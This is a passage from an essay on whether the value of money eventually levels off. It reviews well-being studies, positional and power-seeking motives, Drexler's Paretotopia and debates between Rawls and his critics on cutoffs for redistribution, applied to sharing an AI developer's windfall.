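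Lotteries avoid this problem because chance decides who wins how much. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish players 5 to 22 years after the draw. They compared players only with others whose prizes came from the same random process. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the effect did not fade. The estimates for happiness and mental health were less than half as large and could have been zero.

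Lindqvist and colleagues found a difference between life satisfaction and feelings similar to Kahneman and Deaton's, but in a lottery, where chance decided who got the money. When they converted the prizes into yearly incomes, the effect on life satisfaction was about as large as expected from ordinary comparisons between richer and poorer people. The effect on happiness and mental health was about a third of what would be expected from such comparisons. Much of the link between income and life satisfaction therefore seems to be causal, while the link with feelings may mostly reflect other differences between rich and poor people.

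The lottery study can't show whether the benefit of more money eventually stops. Only eight of the prizes in the sample exceeded $1 million, and most of the useful variation came from prizes between $100,000 and $800,000. A typical player's household could expect about $1.37 million in income over the player's remaining life. For that household, under log utility, the last dollar of a $400,000 prize would still do about three quarters as much good as the first, and a study of this size couldn't reliably detect so small a decline.

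Lindqvist and colleagues cite experiments in which unconditional cash grants to poor people improved well-being in the short run in Kenya and Malawi, but not in Ecuador. Most studies in low- and middle-income countries also find an improvement. The evidence is therefore strongest for the people a windfall would help most, and there is hardly any for incomes like those of a successful AI developer's founders.

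### Millionaires and the very rich

Ordinary surveys include few rich people, and the rich are less likely to answer them. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) uses two surveys covering more than 4,000 millionaires in 17 countries, which a research firm had carried out for a financial institution. Across the wealth bands, average life satisfaction ranged only from 5.79 to 5.97 out of 7 in the first survey, and average happiness ranged from 7.72 to 8.03 out of 10 in the second. People with more than about $8 million in the first survey, or $10 million in the second, were slightly happier than those with one or two million, but more wealth made no detectable difference between those levels.

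Respondents to the second survey also estimated how much more wealth would raise their happiness by one point. About 37% said no increase would. The others most often said they would need twice as much or 50% more, and the pattern was the same at every level of wealth. This would be expected if people judge their wealth in proportions, as a straight-line relationship between happiness and log income implies.

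Killingsworth's later work suggests a much larger effect. *Money and Happiness* (2024) compared 33,269 Americans with wealthy groups of 2,129 and 49 people. Both groups were significantly happier than Americans earning more than $500,000 a year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024). Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* reports that the lowest earners rated their satisfaction just above 4 out of 7 and the wealthiest groups close to 6. It also reports that the gap between middle earners and the wealthy was nearly three times the gap between low and middle earners.

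Money probably explains only part of that jump. The group of 2,129 appears to be the first of Donnelly and colleagues' two samples. Nearly half were worth less than $3 million, and about a third reported personal incomes below $50,000. Many were not obviously richer than an American earning half a million a year, yet every wealth band averaged at least 5.79. If money caused the jump, satisfaction should also have risen steeply within the sample between $1.5 million and $15 million, but it hardly rose. The wealthy groups also came from different countries and decades than the Americans Killingsworth surveyed. The 49 very rich people seem to be from a survey based on the 1983 Forbes list. Killingsworth doubts that money alone would make so large a difference for most people.

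In Killingsworth's comparison, the wealthy groups were happier even than people earning more than $500,000, which is evidence against a plateau at $75,000 or $95,000. In contrast, Jebb and colleagues found that, worldwide, life evaluations were slightly lower above $95,000 than at $95,000. Neither study provides much evidence about whether a fortune of $10 billion benefits its owner more than one of $1 billion.

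### How much people say they want

Another approach is to ask people how much would be enough. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose how much money they would need for it. The options ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, and the top option would have made them the richest person in the world. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Depending on the country, 8% to 39% of people wanted as much as they could get. These people tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence.

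A second study, *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* (Bain and Bongiorno, 2024), reanalysed sixteen years of American surveys that the economist Richard Easterlin had used to argue that wants grow as fast as incomes. About a third of respondents had no unmet wants, and richer people had fewer. The surveys listed only ten goods, such as a second car or a vacation home, so someone who had them all might still have wanted something else. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain replies that economists accepted the same list when it supported their view, and adds that only about half of respondents said they wanted a lot of money.

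These answers are good evidence that many people do not want endless wealth for themselves, but they are less useful for choosing a cutoff. At a 4% return, $10 million would pay $400,000 a year, several times any of the plateaus. Giving $10 million to each of 8.2 billion people would take about 640 years of the world's present output. People may also not know what they would want in a much richer world.

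### Scales with a top, and goods that don't exist yet

A score out of 10 can't keep rising forever. At a slope of 0.4, a person at the world average of 5.5 would reach the top of the ladder if their income grew about 77,000-fold. Any straight line against log income must therefore flatten eventually, even if life keeps getting better. It will flatten sooner if people become reluctant to give higher scores well before they reach 10. Economists estimate η from surveys by finding the curve that best fits the scores. If the scale is compressed near the top, these estimates, including the British one of 1.32, would be too high.

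Lindqvist and colleagues tested how much uneven scales could distort their lottery result. The effect on life satisfaction disappeared only when they assumed that the gap between the 0.1th and 1st percentiles was more than a hundred times the gap between the 10th and the 99.9th. We can therefore be fairly confident about the direction of the effect, but much less confident about the exact shape of the curve, which determines η.

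Easterlin argued in 1974 that richer people are happier than poorer ones, but that countries do not necessarily become happier as they grow richer. Oparina and colleagues find that growth is associated with higher life evaluation in low-income countries. They find no significant link in high-income countries, but their data, from eleven years of slow growth in 28 countries, are too limited to settle the question. Before they add social factors, their estimate for these countries is 1.2 steps per unit of log income, three times the figure for individuals, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to more than 2.5. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, which covers 33 European countries, finds that daily emotions also improve as a country's GDP grows, though it does not claim that growth is the cause.

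If scores do stay flat as rich countries grow, at least two explanations matter for sharing a windfall. People may care about their rank, in which case raising everyone's income together would do little for them. Or they may keep redefining the top of the ladder as the best possible life improves, in which case their scores can't capture the improvement. The best possible life in 2026 includes medicines and technologies that nobody could have had in 1974, so a person who answers 7 today may be much better off than one who answered 7 then. This is another form of Trammell's point about new goods.

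An AI windfall would make both problems worse. Only one in a thousand respondents in the worldwide poll had an income above $372,600, and none has lived in an economy where machines do most of the work. Any plateaus reflect what money could buy in the early twenty-first century.

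## Which gains keep their value for developers, states and the public

Surveys of income and well-being mostly measure what money does for people who spend it on their own lives. People also want money to stay ahead of others, to control what others do, or to fund a project that becomes more valuable as it grows. These wants may never run out, and firms and governments have similar ones. So even if extra income eventually stops making a household more comfortable, an AI developer or a state may continue to value further gains. That alone does not give the developer or the state a claim to keep the money, because a gain can stay valuable to its holder without benefiting anyone else.

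### Rank and goods in fixed supply

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only if meeting those needs lifts them above others. He thought people might soon meet their absolute needs fully enough to prefer turning to other things, but that relative needs might be insatiable because they rise with the general level of wealth.

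Keynes's hundred-year forecast runs to 2030, and people in rich countries still work far more than the fifteen hours a week he imagined. Rivalry with the neighbours can't be the whole reason. A 2019 reply with the same title, *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, points out that people spend more and more on things like health care, which nobody would ordinarily call a relative need. Trammell's example of medicine supports the same conclusion, since absolute needs may take much longer to meet than Keynes expected if each generation can buy treatments that the last one could not.

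The economist Fred Hirsch later called things that growth cannot supply to everyone "positional goods". Some are ranks that only one household can hold, such as being the richest in the street. Others are in fixed supply, such as houses with a sea view. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which AI makes most goods cheap but one good stays in fixed supply. Income from owning assets then feeds back into demand for that good.

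Suppose every household earns 30 and spends a third on land. A windfall payment raises each income to 60, and households still spend a third on land. Rents double, but nobody has more land, and a third of the payment has gone to landowners. A target set as a money income could therefore be met while people remained as badly housed as before.

Researchers have tried to measure the wish for rank by asking people to choose between imaginary worlds. In *Is more always better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) asked respondents whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both worlds. About half chose the first, giving up half their income to be ahead. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a Swedish survey that found income and cars to be highly positional, but not leisure or car safety.

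*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* objects that the answers depend on the survey's design and on what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show they care about real income. Migration supports the objection, since millions of people move to richer countries where they rank lower than they did at home. Still, survey design doesn't easily explain why the same people care about rank for cars and not for car safety. The wish for rank is probably real, though weaker than the answers about imaginary worlds suggest.

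The wish for rank gives the rich a reason to want more money, but it gives no one else a reason to let them keep it. Suppose three founders hold 900, 600 and 300 units, and a rule takes nine tenths from each. They end up with 90, 60 and 30, in the same order and the same proportions. If rank was all they wanted from the money, they have lost nothing. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, the economist Robert Frank makes the related argument that spending on position imposes large economic costs on other people, and he proposes a remedy modelled on pollution charges. The founders example depends on the rule covering all the rivals, because a rule that took nine tenths from only the richest founder would drop that founder to last place.

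### Power over one's own life and over others

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest that the marginal value of power also falls fairly fast for typical individuals. They say most people would much rather have certain power over one life, their own, than a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of no power. Both options give power over one life on average, so if people prefer the certain one, power over ten lives is worth less than ten times as much to them as power over one. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that a good arrangement would spread power fairly widely, at least enough for people to keep a decent degree of control over their own lives.

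The example is persuasive evidence that people value autonomy, but weaker evidence about their wish to rule others. The safe option gives the chooser control of only their own life, and losing the gamble means losing that control. A fairer test of that wish would let choosers keep control of their own lives either way, and offer them certain power over one other person or a 10% chance of power over ten. Many people would want neither, but someone who did want power over others might well take the gamble. Bostrom and colleagues limit their claim to typical individuals, and the people who run AI companies and governments are not a random sample of humanity.

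For a state, the nearest thing to power over one's own life is security from attack. If a state could be sure of that, extra strength might add little. But its security depends on how strong its rivals are. Suppose a state's chance of winning a war is

a / (a + b),

where a is its own strength and b its rival's. With equal strengths, each has a chance of one half. If both become a thousand times stronger, the chance is still one half, and a further 10% lead is worth exactly as much as before. For a state in this position, the value of power falls only when it pulls ahead of its rival.

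In some contests, additional power becomes more valuable as a state gains more of it. Bostrom and colleagues mention that the first to build superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder determine the future alone. Just below that threshold, a little more power could be worth more to a state than everything it already has. A government that expected to lose might then accept a gamble that most people would refuse.

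Firms also have less reason than individuals to avoid gambles. A person who loses power over their own life loses nearly everything, but the owners of a bankrupt company keep their other savings. An investor with equal stakes in ten companies would hardly mind if each traded a certain gain for a 10% chance of ten times as much, provided the outcomes were independent. The falling marginal value of power for typical people therefore doesn't apply to firms or states, but it does give ordinary citizens a strong reason to want limits on both.

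Governments have usually had to give soldiers, officials and taxpayers something in return for their cooperation, which limits how much rulers can keep for themselves. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated security and surveillance could weaken this limit by letting a regime survive without support from wider elites or the public and take a larger share of national output.

### Aims that grow with resources

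Even people with no interest in rank or power can have aims with no natural stopping point. Someone who values creating good lives, for example, may think two million of them twice as good as one million. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) asks how to make the long-term future as good as possible, not just survivable. In the essays they wrote together, he and Fin Moorhouse call a moral view linear if the value people can achieve grows in proportion to the resources they control.

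Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* estimates that humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the rest unused would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. No windfall that a company could earn on Earth would come close to saturation on this view.

A view that puts an upper limit on value can lead to the same behaviour as a linear view. If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, and the universe already holds a vast amount of good, everything humanity could add covers only a very short stretch of the curve, and that stretch is practically a straight line. Saturation matters in practice only if the limit is low and applies to what humanity itself adds.

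Forethought finds such views hard to defend. Suppose we add up goods and bads separately, with a limit on each, and think a flourishing society in a single solar system would get halfway to the limit on goods. By symmetry, a single solar system's worth of suffering would get halfway to the limit on bads. Humanity could then settle all 10²² stars within its reach and lose more than half the value it might have achieved because one solar system was full of suffering. These are problems for a theory of the best possible future, but they don't show that extra income is always worth something to a household, and many people's aims for their money have little to do with such a theory.

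Proportional aims can also be selfish. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the examples of a person who thinks 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or who wants as many blissful copies of themselves as possible, or who collects galaxies for the sake of owning them. Even a weak wish of this kind can come to dominate a rich person's spending. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* uses an invented person whose utility works out as

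√x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g.

Here x is the money they spend on ordinary comforts, y is what they spend on simulated copies of themselves, and g is what everyone together spends on something all people value a little, such as new and flourishing civilisations. The marginal value of comforts is 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 when x reaches 400. Beyond that, they gain more by spending on copies. With $10,000, they spend $400 on comforts and $9,600 on copies. With $100 trillion, they still spend $400 on comforts and the rest on copies, and an extra dollar is still worth 0.025 to them.

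Billionaires' giving so far lends little support to the idea that a developer's founders would share a windfall without being obliged to. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This may understate their generosity, because it excludes what they leave to charity when they die. Forethought sees some force in the argument that people with enough money should eventually give most of it away if comforts lose their value quickly and helping others loses it slowly, but notes how little of this is visible so far.

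### What the public gains

For ordinary people, the first benefits of a windfall would go to consumption, health and security, where extra money matters less as people get richer. A payment to everyone can't raise average rank, because one person can rise only if another falls. In an experiment by the economist Francisco Alpizar and colleagues, about 45% of the benefit of a higher income came from having more than others. If that is right, a raise that everyone gets is worth only about 55% as much to each person as one they get alone. Sharing equally would still help the poor most, but the public would gain less from very large universal payments than the benefits of individual raises would suggest.

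People might also want to spend part of a windfall on shared aims, and the result would depend heavily on how they decide. In Forethought's example, 10 billion people have $10,000 each. If each spends separately, $4 trillion goes on comforts, $96 trillion on copies and nothing on the shared good, because a dollar spent on it is worth almost nothing to the person who pays. If a tax makes everyone contribute together, each dollar a person pays comes with a dollar from every other person, so it buys $10 billion of the shared good. People prefer that to copies, so each spends $100 on comforts and the other $99 trillion goes to the shared good.

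A rule that paid out the whole windfall as cash could therefore leave some things unfunded that people would gladly have paid for together. This result depends on the invented preferences. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their money to good causes regardless of how much good each dollar does, and for them the tax would change nothing. If private wants stop completely at some amount, a single owner who cared at all about the shared good could even fund more of it than 10 billion people could, because only one person's private wants would have to be met.

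### What developers gain

A developer's windfall has several uses, and only some resemble household spending. The value of extra money falls most clearly when founders spend it on themselves. At a 4% return, a $10 billion fortune pays about $1.1 million a day. A founder could spend more than that on a bigger yacht than a rival's or on a new treatment against ageing, but the yacht is a competition for status, and the treatment would probably cost far less than a trillion-dollar profit. Consumption is therefore a poor reason to let founders keep most of a windfall.

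Investors need a certain expected return before they will invest, and although they would still value more, they don't need it to be persuaded. If they require 10% a year for ten years and expect only one investment in ten to pay off, that one has to return about 26 times what they put into it. How much good any excess would do depends on who finally receives it. An extra $1 billion for a pension fund with a million members is $1,000 each, which may do more good than $1 billion for one founder.

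Reinvestment is harder to judge because nobody is benefiting from the money as income yet. Its value falls if each new data centre earns less than the last, regardless of how rich the owners are. Keynes retold a scene from Lewis Carroll to mock people who always put off enjoyment. In it, a professor owes a tailor £2,000 and offers to double it if the tailor will wait another year. The tailor agrees, and since it is always worth waiting for twice as much, the professor never has to pay.

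If a sharing rule exempted all reinvested profit, the public could keep being promised larger payments later and never receive them. Taxing reinvestment fully could also be a mistake, since new capacity can cut prices or produce better medicines. Delay is worthwhile when the investment grows faster than the recipients' need for the money falls, so it benefits people who will stay poor more than people who will soon be rich anyway. A rule could allow for this by setting a date when deferred payments fall due.

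Influence over the technology may be the gain that developers value longest. Founders who believe they would handle powerful AI more carefully than their rivals have a reason to want every extra dollar for chips and staff, even if they don't care about luxury. Their rivals can believe the same about themselves. Bostrom and colleagues warn that the resulting race could lead developers to spend less on safety research and to resist delays for testing. Extra money would then keep its full value to each firm while making the outcome worse for everyone. As with the three founders, taking the same share from all the leading firms would leave their relative positions unchanged, but if only one firm promised to share, it could fall behind.

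### What states gain, and whether abundance makes them cooperate

A government that spends a windfall on its citizens' health, schools and incomes gets roughly the same diminishing returns as the citizens themselves. Military and economic strength relative to rivals doesn't lose value in the same way, as the formula for winning a war showed. This makes a state reluctant to share with a rival or to stop accumulating resources, but it is a weaker reason to give nothing away. If two equal states compete and one gives 0.1% of its resources to people who pose no threat, its chance of winning falls only from 50% to 49.975%. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its resources would give everyone in the world an excellent life.

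The engineer Eric Drexler thinks abundance could change the contest between rival powers. His talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018), on how AI could align their interests, uses "Paretotopia" for outcomes in which all parties gain enormously. The name comes from "Pareto improvement", the economist's term for a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Drexler starts with two parties dividing a fixed stock, so that one's gain is the other's loss. If the stock grows by half and one party takes 90% of it, the other ends up much poorer than it began. If the stock grows a thousandfold, even a party with 10% ends up much richer.

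Drexler assumes log utility. If two parties each start with half a unit and the total grows a thousandfold, an equal share raises a party's utility by log(500/0.5), or about 6.9. Taking 90% raises it by log(900/0.5), or about 7.5. The larger share adds less than a tenth to the party's utility gain, and pursuing it risks a conflict that could destroy the rest. Drexler concludes that aiming for a share the others find reasonable is the better strategy.

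Under log utility, taking 90% instead of 50% adds the same 0.6 at any level of wealth, because only the ratio of the two shares matters. Abundance makes greed less attractive because the greedy party has more to lose. One measure of this is the highest chance of failure a party would accept when trying to take 90%, if failure returns both parties to their starting point. The table adds two cases in which a party also values its resources relative to its rival's, measured by the log of their ratio.

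| What the party values | Total grows by half | Total grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Its own resources, η = 1 | 59% | 8% |
| Its own resources, η = 2 | 47% | 0.04% |
| 55% its own resources (η = 1), 45% the ratio to its rival's | 85% | 26% |
| Only the ratio to its rival's | any chance below 100% | any chance below 100% |

Drexler's argument is strong for a party that cares only about its own resources, and overwhelming at η = 2. It fails completely for a party that cares only about its position relative to its rival. That party gains nothing from growth it shares equally, so it loses nothing by destroying that growth. If failure would leave the rival with 90%, the party would accept up to a 50% chance of failure, regardless of how much there was to divide.

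In a 2024 article with the same title as his earlier talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler accepts that concern for status can limit cooperation and that the desire for power over others remains a problem. He responds to the first problem by arguing that everyone can live well while the order of wealth stays the same. In the talk, billionaires stay on top and build starships while the world's poor have only orbital spacecraft. This should satisfy people who want to keep a high rank, but it offers nothing to those who want a higher one, which may include states that see themselves as wronged or rising powers.

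Drexler hopes states can escape the security dilemma, in which each side's defensive weapons look threatening to the other and both keep arming. If AI enabled defences that clearly could not be used to attack, a state could be safe beside a richer rival. Its strength relative to that rival would then matter less, and its gains would be more like a household's. Much of the case for cooperation between states therefore depends on whether such defences are technically possible, which abundance alone does not ensure.

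The argument also requires the parties to see the whole expansion in advance. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* calls this a single-step decision and warns that a series of small decisions would not be the same. Thousandfold growth is about seventeen successive increases of 50%. If two parties treated each increase as a separate contest, starting from equal shares, they would accept a 59% chance of failure every time, and that figure would never fall to the 8% in the table. A sharing agreement would therefore have to cover the long run from the start, before the parties began competing for the next year's gain.

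### Dividing resources between satiable and proportional aims

When some people's aims are easy to satisfy and others' are not, both groups can get almost everything they want. Forethought imagines a large group who want a flourishing society of a familiar kind and a smaller group who want as much well-being in the universe as possible. The first group takes the Milky Way, and the second takes every other galaxy humanity can reach. The second group gives up about one 20-billionth of its resources, and the first loses nothing it cares about. By the same logic, a developer or a state with proportional aims could give every person a good life using very little of its resources, which is part of the case for what Bostrom and colleagues call epsilon-magnanimity.

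Two groups with different proportional aims have less to gain from trade. If each takes half the galaxies, each gets half of what it wanted. They might find a use of resources that serves both, such as a society that is both very free and very happy. But even if that use achieved 99.999% of the best result for each group in every galaxy, each would only about double what it would get from half the galaxies. Two groups who worship different gods might not find any shared use. Bargaining also allows threats. Someone who cares nothing about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract resources from someone who does care, and Forethought thinks that threats could destroy much of the value that trade creates even if only a few are carried out.

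The date of the bargain affects what people will accept. While people are poor, they care most about goods whose added value falls quickly as they get more of them, so a modest share of future resources can give them most of what they want. After they become very rich, those wants are met, and the value of what they want next may grow in proportion to resources. Forethought points out that they would then be much harder to satisfy.

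This makes an early agreement easier to reach, but people might sell their claims for too little. The invented person who spends $400 on comforts would be delighted with a guarantee of $400 while living on $50, but once they had it, they would find they could still use every further dollar. People who agree now to a cutoff at a decent income would be making the same trade, without knowing what they will want once they have that income.

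## Duties that end when a target is reached

Some philosophers think that justice gives people no claim to more than a decent income, though people who accept a cutoff there may be giving up more than they realise. The best-known argument for a cutoff is about aid between countries. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) argues that societies with just or decent institutions must help struggling societies to build their own, and that this duty ends once those institutions are in place.

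In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that inequalities within a country are just only if they benefit its worst-off members as much as possible. This rule, the difference principle, has no target at which it stops applying. Philosophers such as Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge thought it should apply to the whole world, because people don't choose their country of birth any more than they choose their parents. Rawls disagreed, which surprised many of his readers. He thought a global version would keep requiring redistribution after every society had what it needed to govern itself.

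### Helping societies to govern themselves

Rawls calls a society well-ordered if it is liberal or at least "decent". A decent society need not be a democracy, but it respects basic human rights, consults its members and leaves its neighbours in peace. A burdened society is also peaceful, but it lacks the political traditions, the skills and often the money or technology to become well-ordered. Well-ordered societies must help it until it can manage its own affairs. After that they owe it no assistance, even if it is still fairly poor.

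Money may do little to reach this target, which is a set of institutions rather than an income. Rawls believed that political culture matters far more to a country's wealth than natural resources do, and contrasted resource-poor Japan, which prospered, with resource-rich Argentina, which struggled. He also relied on Amartya Sen's study of four famines, in which food production had not fallen far enough to cause famine under a decent government with a reasonable system of relief. Rawls concluded that money is often essential but can't correct injustice by itself. He put more hope in advice, pressure over human rights, and equal justice for women. Even a vast AI windfall might bring little progress towards this target in a country with corrupt rulers.

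Rawls sees no need to narrow the remaining gaps in wealth once every society is well-ordered. Within a country, he says, large gaps can leave the poor in hardship, mark them as inferior or give the rich too much political influence. He thinks these problems largely disappear between well-ordered societies. Each can give its members a worthwhile life. A people that wants to be richer can save more or borrow, so it has no good reason to feel inferior. Peoples who negotiate as equals will also agree on fair terms of trade.

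Suppose two societies are both just, but the poorest people in one are worse off than the poorest in the other. A transfer could help the worse-off group without damaging either society's institutions. Rawls's theory favors neither making the transfer nor withholding it. He accepts this consequence, but many readers find it hard to accept. Cosmopolitans, who judge arrangements by how they affect individuals wherever they live, would make the transfer.

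### Two societies that choose differently

Rawls defends the cutoff with two examples. In one, two well-ordered societies start with the same wealth and population. One decides to industrialise and save more, while the other prefers a more rural and leisurely life. Some decades later, the society that saved is twice as rich as the other. Rawls thinks it would be wrong to tax it to benefit the other.

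Suppose both societies start with an average income of 100, and the saving society then grows by 2% a year while the leisurely one does not grow. After 35 years, their average incomes are 200 and 100. A rule that kept incomes equal would then move 50 a year from the saving society to the leisurely one, leaving the savers only half of what they had gained by saving. The payments would continue for as long as the savers went on saving more.

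In Rawls's other example, two societies start with fast-growing populations, and both treat women justly. In the first, women flourish in politics and business, and the population gradually stops growing. In the second, religious and social values that women freely hold keep the birth rate high. Some decades later, the first society is twice as rich, and Rawls again thinks it owes the other nothing.

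In both examples, Rawls rules out poverty caused by bad government or a lack of basic means, so the remaining gap reflects what each people wanted. This makes the examples persuasive, but they show only that a society may have no claim to share in wealth it chose to forgo. It may still have a claim when the gap has another cause.

Rawls objects mainly to redistribution principles that apply "continuously without end", not to global redistribution as such. He says an egalitarian principle with a target and a cutoff could be much the same as his own duty of assistance, apart from practical matters of taxation and administration. The disagreement would then be about where to set the target.

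### Saving for the next generation

Rawls had already argued that another duty, saving for future generations, has an end point. Under his just savings principle, each generation must pass on enough capital for the next to have just institutions. Once those institutions are secure, justice no longer requires net saving, though a society may continue it. People must still maintain buildings and machines and use natural resources carefully.

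Rawls took the idea partly from the nineteenth-century philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill, who thought an economy could stop growing without leaving its people worse off. Rawls saw the belief that growth must go on indefinitely, with no goal, as the outlook of the business class in a capitalist society. He thought the savings duty and the duty of assistance express the same idea. Both exist to bring about just institutions, which don't require great wealth.

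Kamminga (2018), in *The Internal-Rawlsian Unsustainability of Rawls's Duty of Assistance*, finds the comparison between assistance and saving strained, because a people saves for its own descendants but assists strangers whom Rawls otherwise holds responsible for themselves. The comparison explains why a duty of assistance would end, but not why societies have such a duty at all. Kamminga concludes that Rawls's international theory can't justify the duty and can support, at most, more limited principles such as correcting harm. This argument doesn't support extending the duty, since it gives reason to doubt that the theory supports even as much help for the poor as Rawls claimed.

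### The case for sharing without an end

In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, Pogge (1994) replied to an earlier version of Rawls's argument by proposing a global resources tax. Each country would own the resources in its territory but pay a tax on whatever it extracted, and the tax could also cover pollution. Pogge compares humanity's claim on these resources to preferred stock, which gives its holder a share of the proceeds but no control. The money would go to the world's poor, through their governments where those governments would use it well. If a country refused to pay, the others would put duties on its trade, so the scheme would not need a world government.

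Pogge suggested that all countries together pay up to 1% of world output each year, or about $270 billion at the time. A $2 tax on each barrel of oil would have raised about a sixth of that. *The Windfall Clause* also uses 1% of world output, but to measure a single firm's yearly profit rather than to limit total payments.

The tax would have only part of the effect Rawls feared. The industrialising society in his example would pay more than the leisurely one because it would use more oil and metal, but the leisurely society would receive money only if it were among the poorest in the world. Pogge thought that because today's inequalities built up over many decades, even a small tax could keep them in check if applied every year. He offered it as a first step that almost any egalitarian would welcome, not as his full view of global justice. Rawls notes that a later version of Pogge's proposal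 does have a target and a cutoff.

Pogge also denies that the tax takes something that already belongs entirely to the taxed countries. People could change the rule that each country keeps all the oil beneath it, and that rule disadvantages countries without oil. If the poor own a share of the world's resources, their payments are closer to dividends than to aid. Aid can end when the need ends, but shareholders remain entitled to their dividends even once they are comfortable.

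Tan (2001), in *Critical Notice*, a review of Rawls's book, draws a similar distinction between duties of humanity, which concern how people use what they own, and duties of justice, which determine what they own in the first place. Rawls argues that a duty of assistance already covers the basic needs that concern his critics, but Tan replies that this takes the present division of the world's wealth for granted. Donors who think they are giving away their own money may also feel entitled to attach conditions, which they could not do as easily if the money already belonged to the recipients.

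### Who made the choice?

In Rawls's examples, a whole people makes a choice and then bears the consequences. Tan objects that those who bear them often did not make the choice. Thirty-five years after the leisurely society turned down industry, many of its members are too young to have taken part. In a decent society that is not a democracy, most of their parents may have had no vote either. Following Beitz, Tan compares these younger members to children whose parents made bad decisions. Within a country, Rawls would not let those decisions deprive the children of equal basic rights or fair opportunities.

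Respecting a people's choices also does not require it to bear their whole cost. Pogge (2004), in *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, suggests that a self-governing society should bear a disproportionate share of the cost while others take on some of it. In the example with incomes of 200 and 100, a transfer of 10 would leave 190 and 110. The savers would keep nine tenths of their gain, so the decision to save would still matter a great deal. Pogge favors sharing the cost because some of those affected had no part in the decision, and because luck often strongly affects how a decision turns out.

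Pogge also thinks a fixed minimum does too little to protect poor countries in later negotiations. He imagines a world where 15% of people live in countries with average incomes of about $30,000, and everyone else lives in countries with average incomes of about $1,200. The rich countries control 82% of output and fully honour the duty of assistance. They still have more expertise and the markets that everyone wants to sell in, so they can shape agreements on trade, loans and patents in their own favour, grow faster, and bargain from a stronger position next time.

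As evidence, Pogge cites United Nations figures showing that between 1975 and 1997 average income rose by 53% in industrialised countries and fell by 15% in the poorest ones. The figures fit his account but can't show that unequal bargaining caused the divergence. The later growth of China and India also shows that poor countries can catch up without first matching the bargaining power of rich ones. Pogge accepts that governments and cultures matter, but argues that foreign wealth affects them too, for example when companies bribe officials or powerful states support a friendly faction. If that is right, large gaps between countries can damage the institutions that Rawls wants to protect.

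Pogge uses Rawls's own method to argue against him. Rawls asks which rules representatives of different peoples would accept if they did not know how rich or powerful their own people were. He assumes that they care only about keeping their institutions just. Pogge argues that if they also cared even slightly about living standards, they would prefer the tax, because the money would do more good in a poor society than in a rich one. Even if they cared only about institutions, he argues, the danger of foreign corruption would give them a reason to limit inequality.

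Defenders of Rawls have offered another reason to treat countries differently from fellow citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013, revised June 2026) reports that several of them argue people have demanding duties of equality only to those who live under the same coercive legal system. A state forces its citizens to obey its property and tax laws, so it must be able to justify those laws to the citizens who do worst under them. No world state imposes such laws on everyone.

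Tan (2006), in *The Boundary of Justice and the Justice of Boundaries*, replies that international law also coerces people. Trade rules, patents, immigration controls and each state's ownership of its resources limit what people can do, and almost nobody can escape them. The reply is especially strong for intellectual property. An AI developer can collect money abroad largely because foreign courts enforce its contracts and copyrights. Foreign governments therefore help create its profits, which seems to give their citizens some claim to a justification. It is harder to say whether their claim is as strong as that of the developer's fellow citizens, since domestic law governs far more of a person's life than trade law does.

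### A higher target

*Global Justice without an end?* (Tasioulas, 2005) agrees with Rawls that the duty to help other societies should have a target and a cutoff. But it argues that Rawls's target is too low, because a society can reach it while guaranteeing its people only subsistence. Tasioulas would continue assistance until the society respects everyone's right to an adequate standard of living.

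He traces the mistake to Rawls's account of human rights. Rawls uses a short list of rights to decide when a state has behaved so badly that others may intervene. The list has to be short because intervention may mean sanctions or war. But the conditions that justify invading a country are a poor guide to when other countries may stop helping it. If a government leaves its people barely fed, an invasion may not be justified, but the people may still need help.

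This objection seems right, and it does not require accepting a global difference principle. But it makes the target less stable. People usually judge whether housing or medical care is adequate by what is available at the time, so the standard may rise as the world grows richer. A society that had reached the target could then fall short of it again, and the duty would resume.

### Enough for each person

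Other philosophers apply a similar idea to individuals. Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters morally is whether each person has enough. If everyone did, he thought, it would not matter that some had more than others. Philosophers call this view sufficientarianism.

Roger Crisp defended a version of this view in 2003. He imagined a choice between giving fine wine to ten rich people and giving it to ten thousand people who were richer still. It seems absurd to favour the ten because they are slightly worse off, when both groups live in luxury. Crisp argued that this is because people deserve special priority only if their situation would arouse compassion, and neither group's would.

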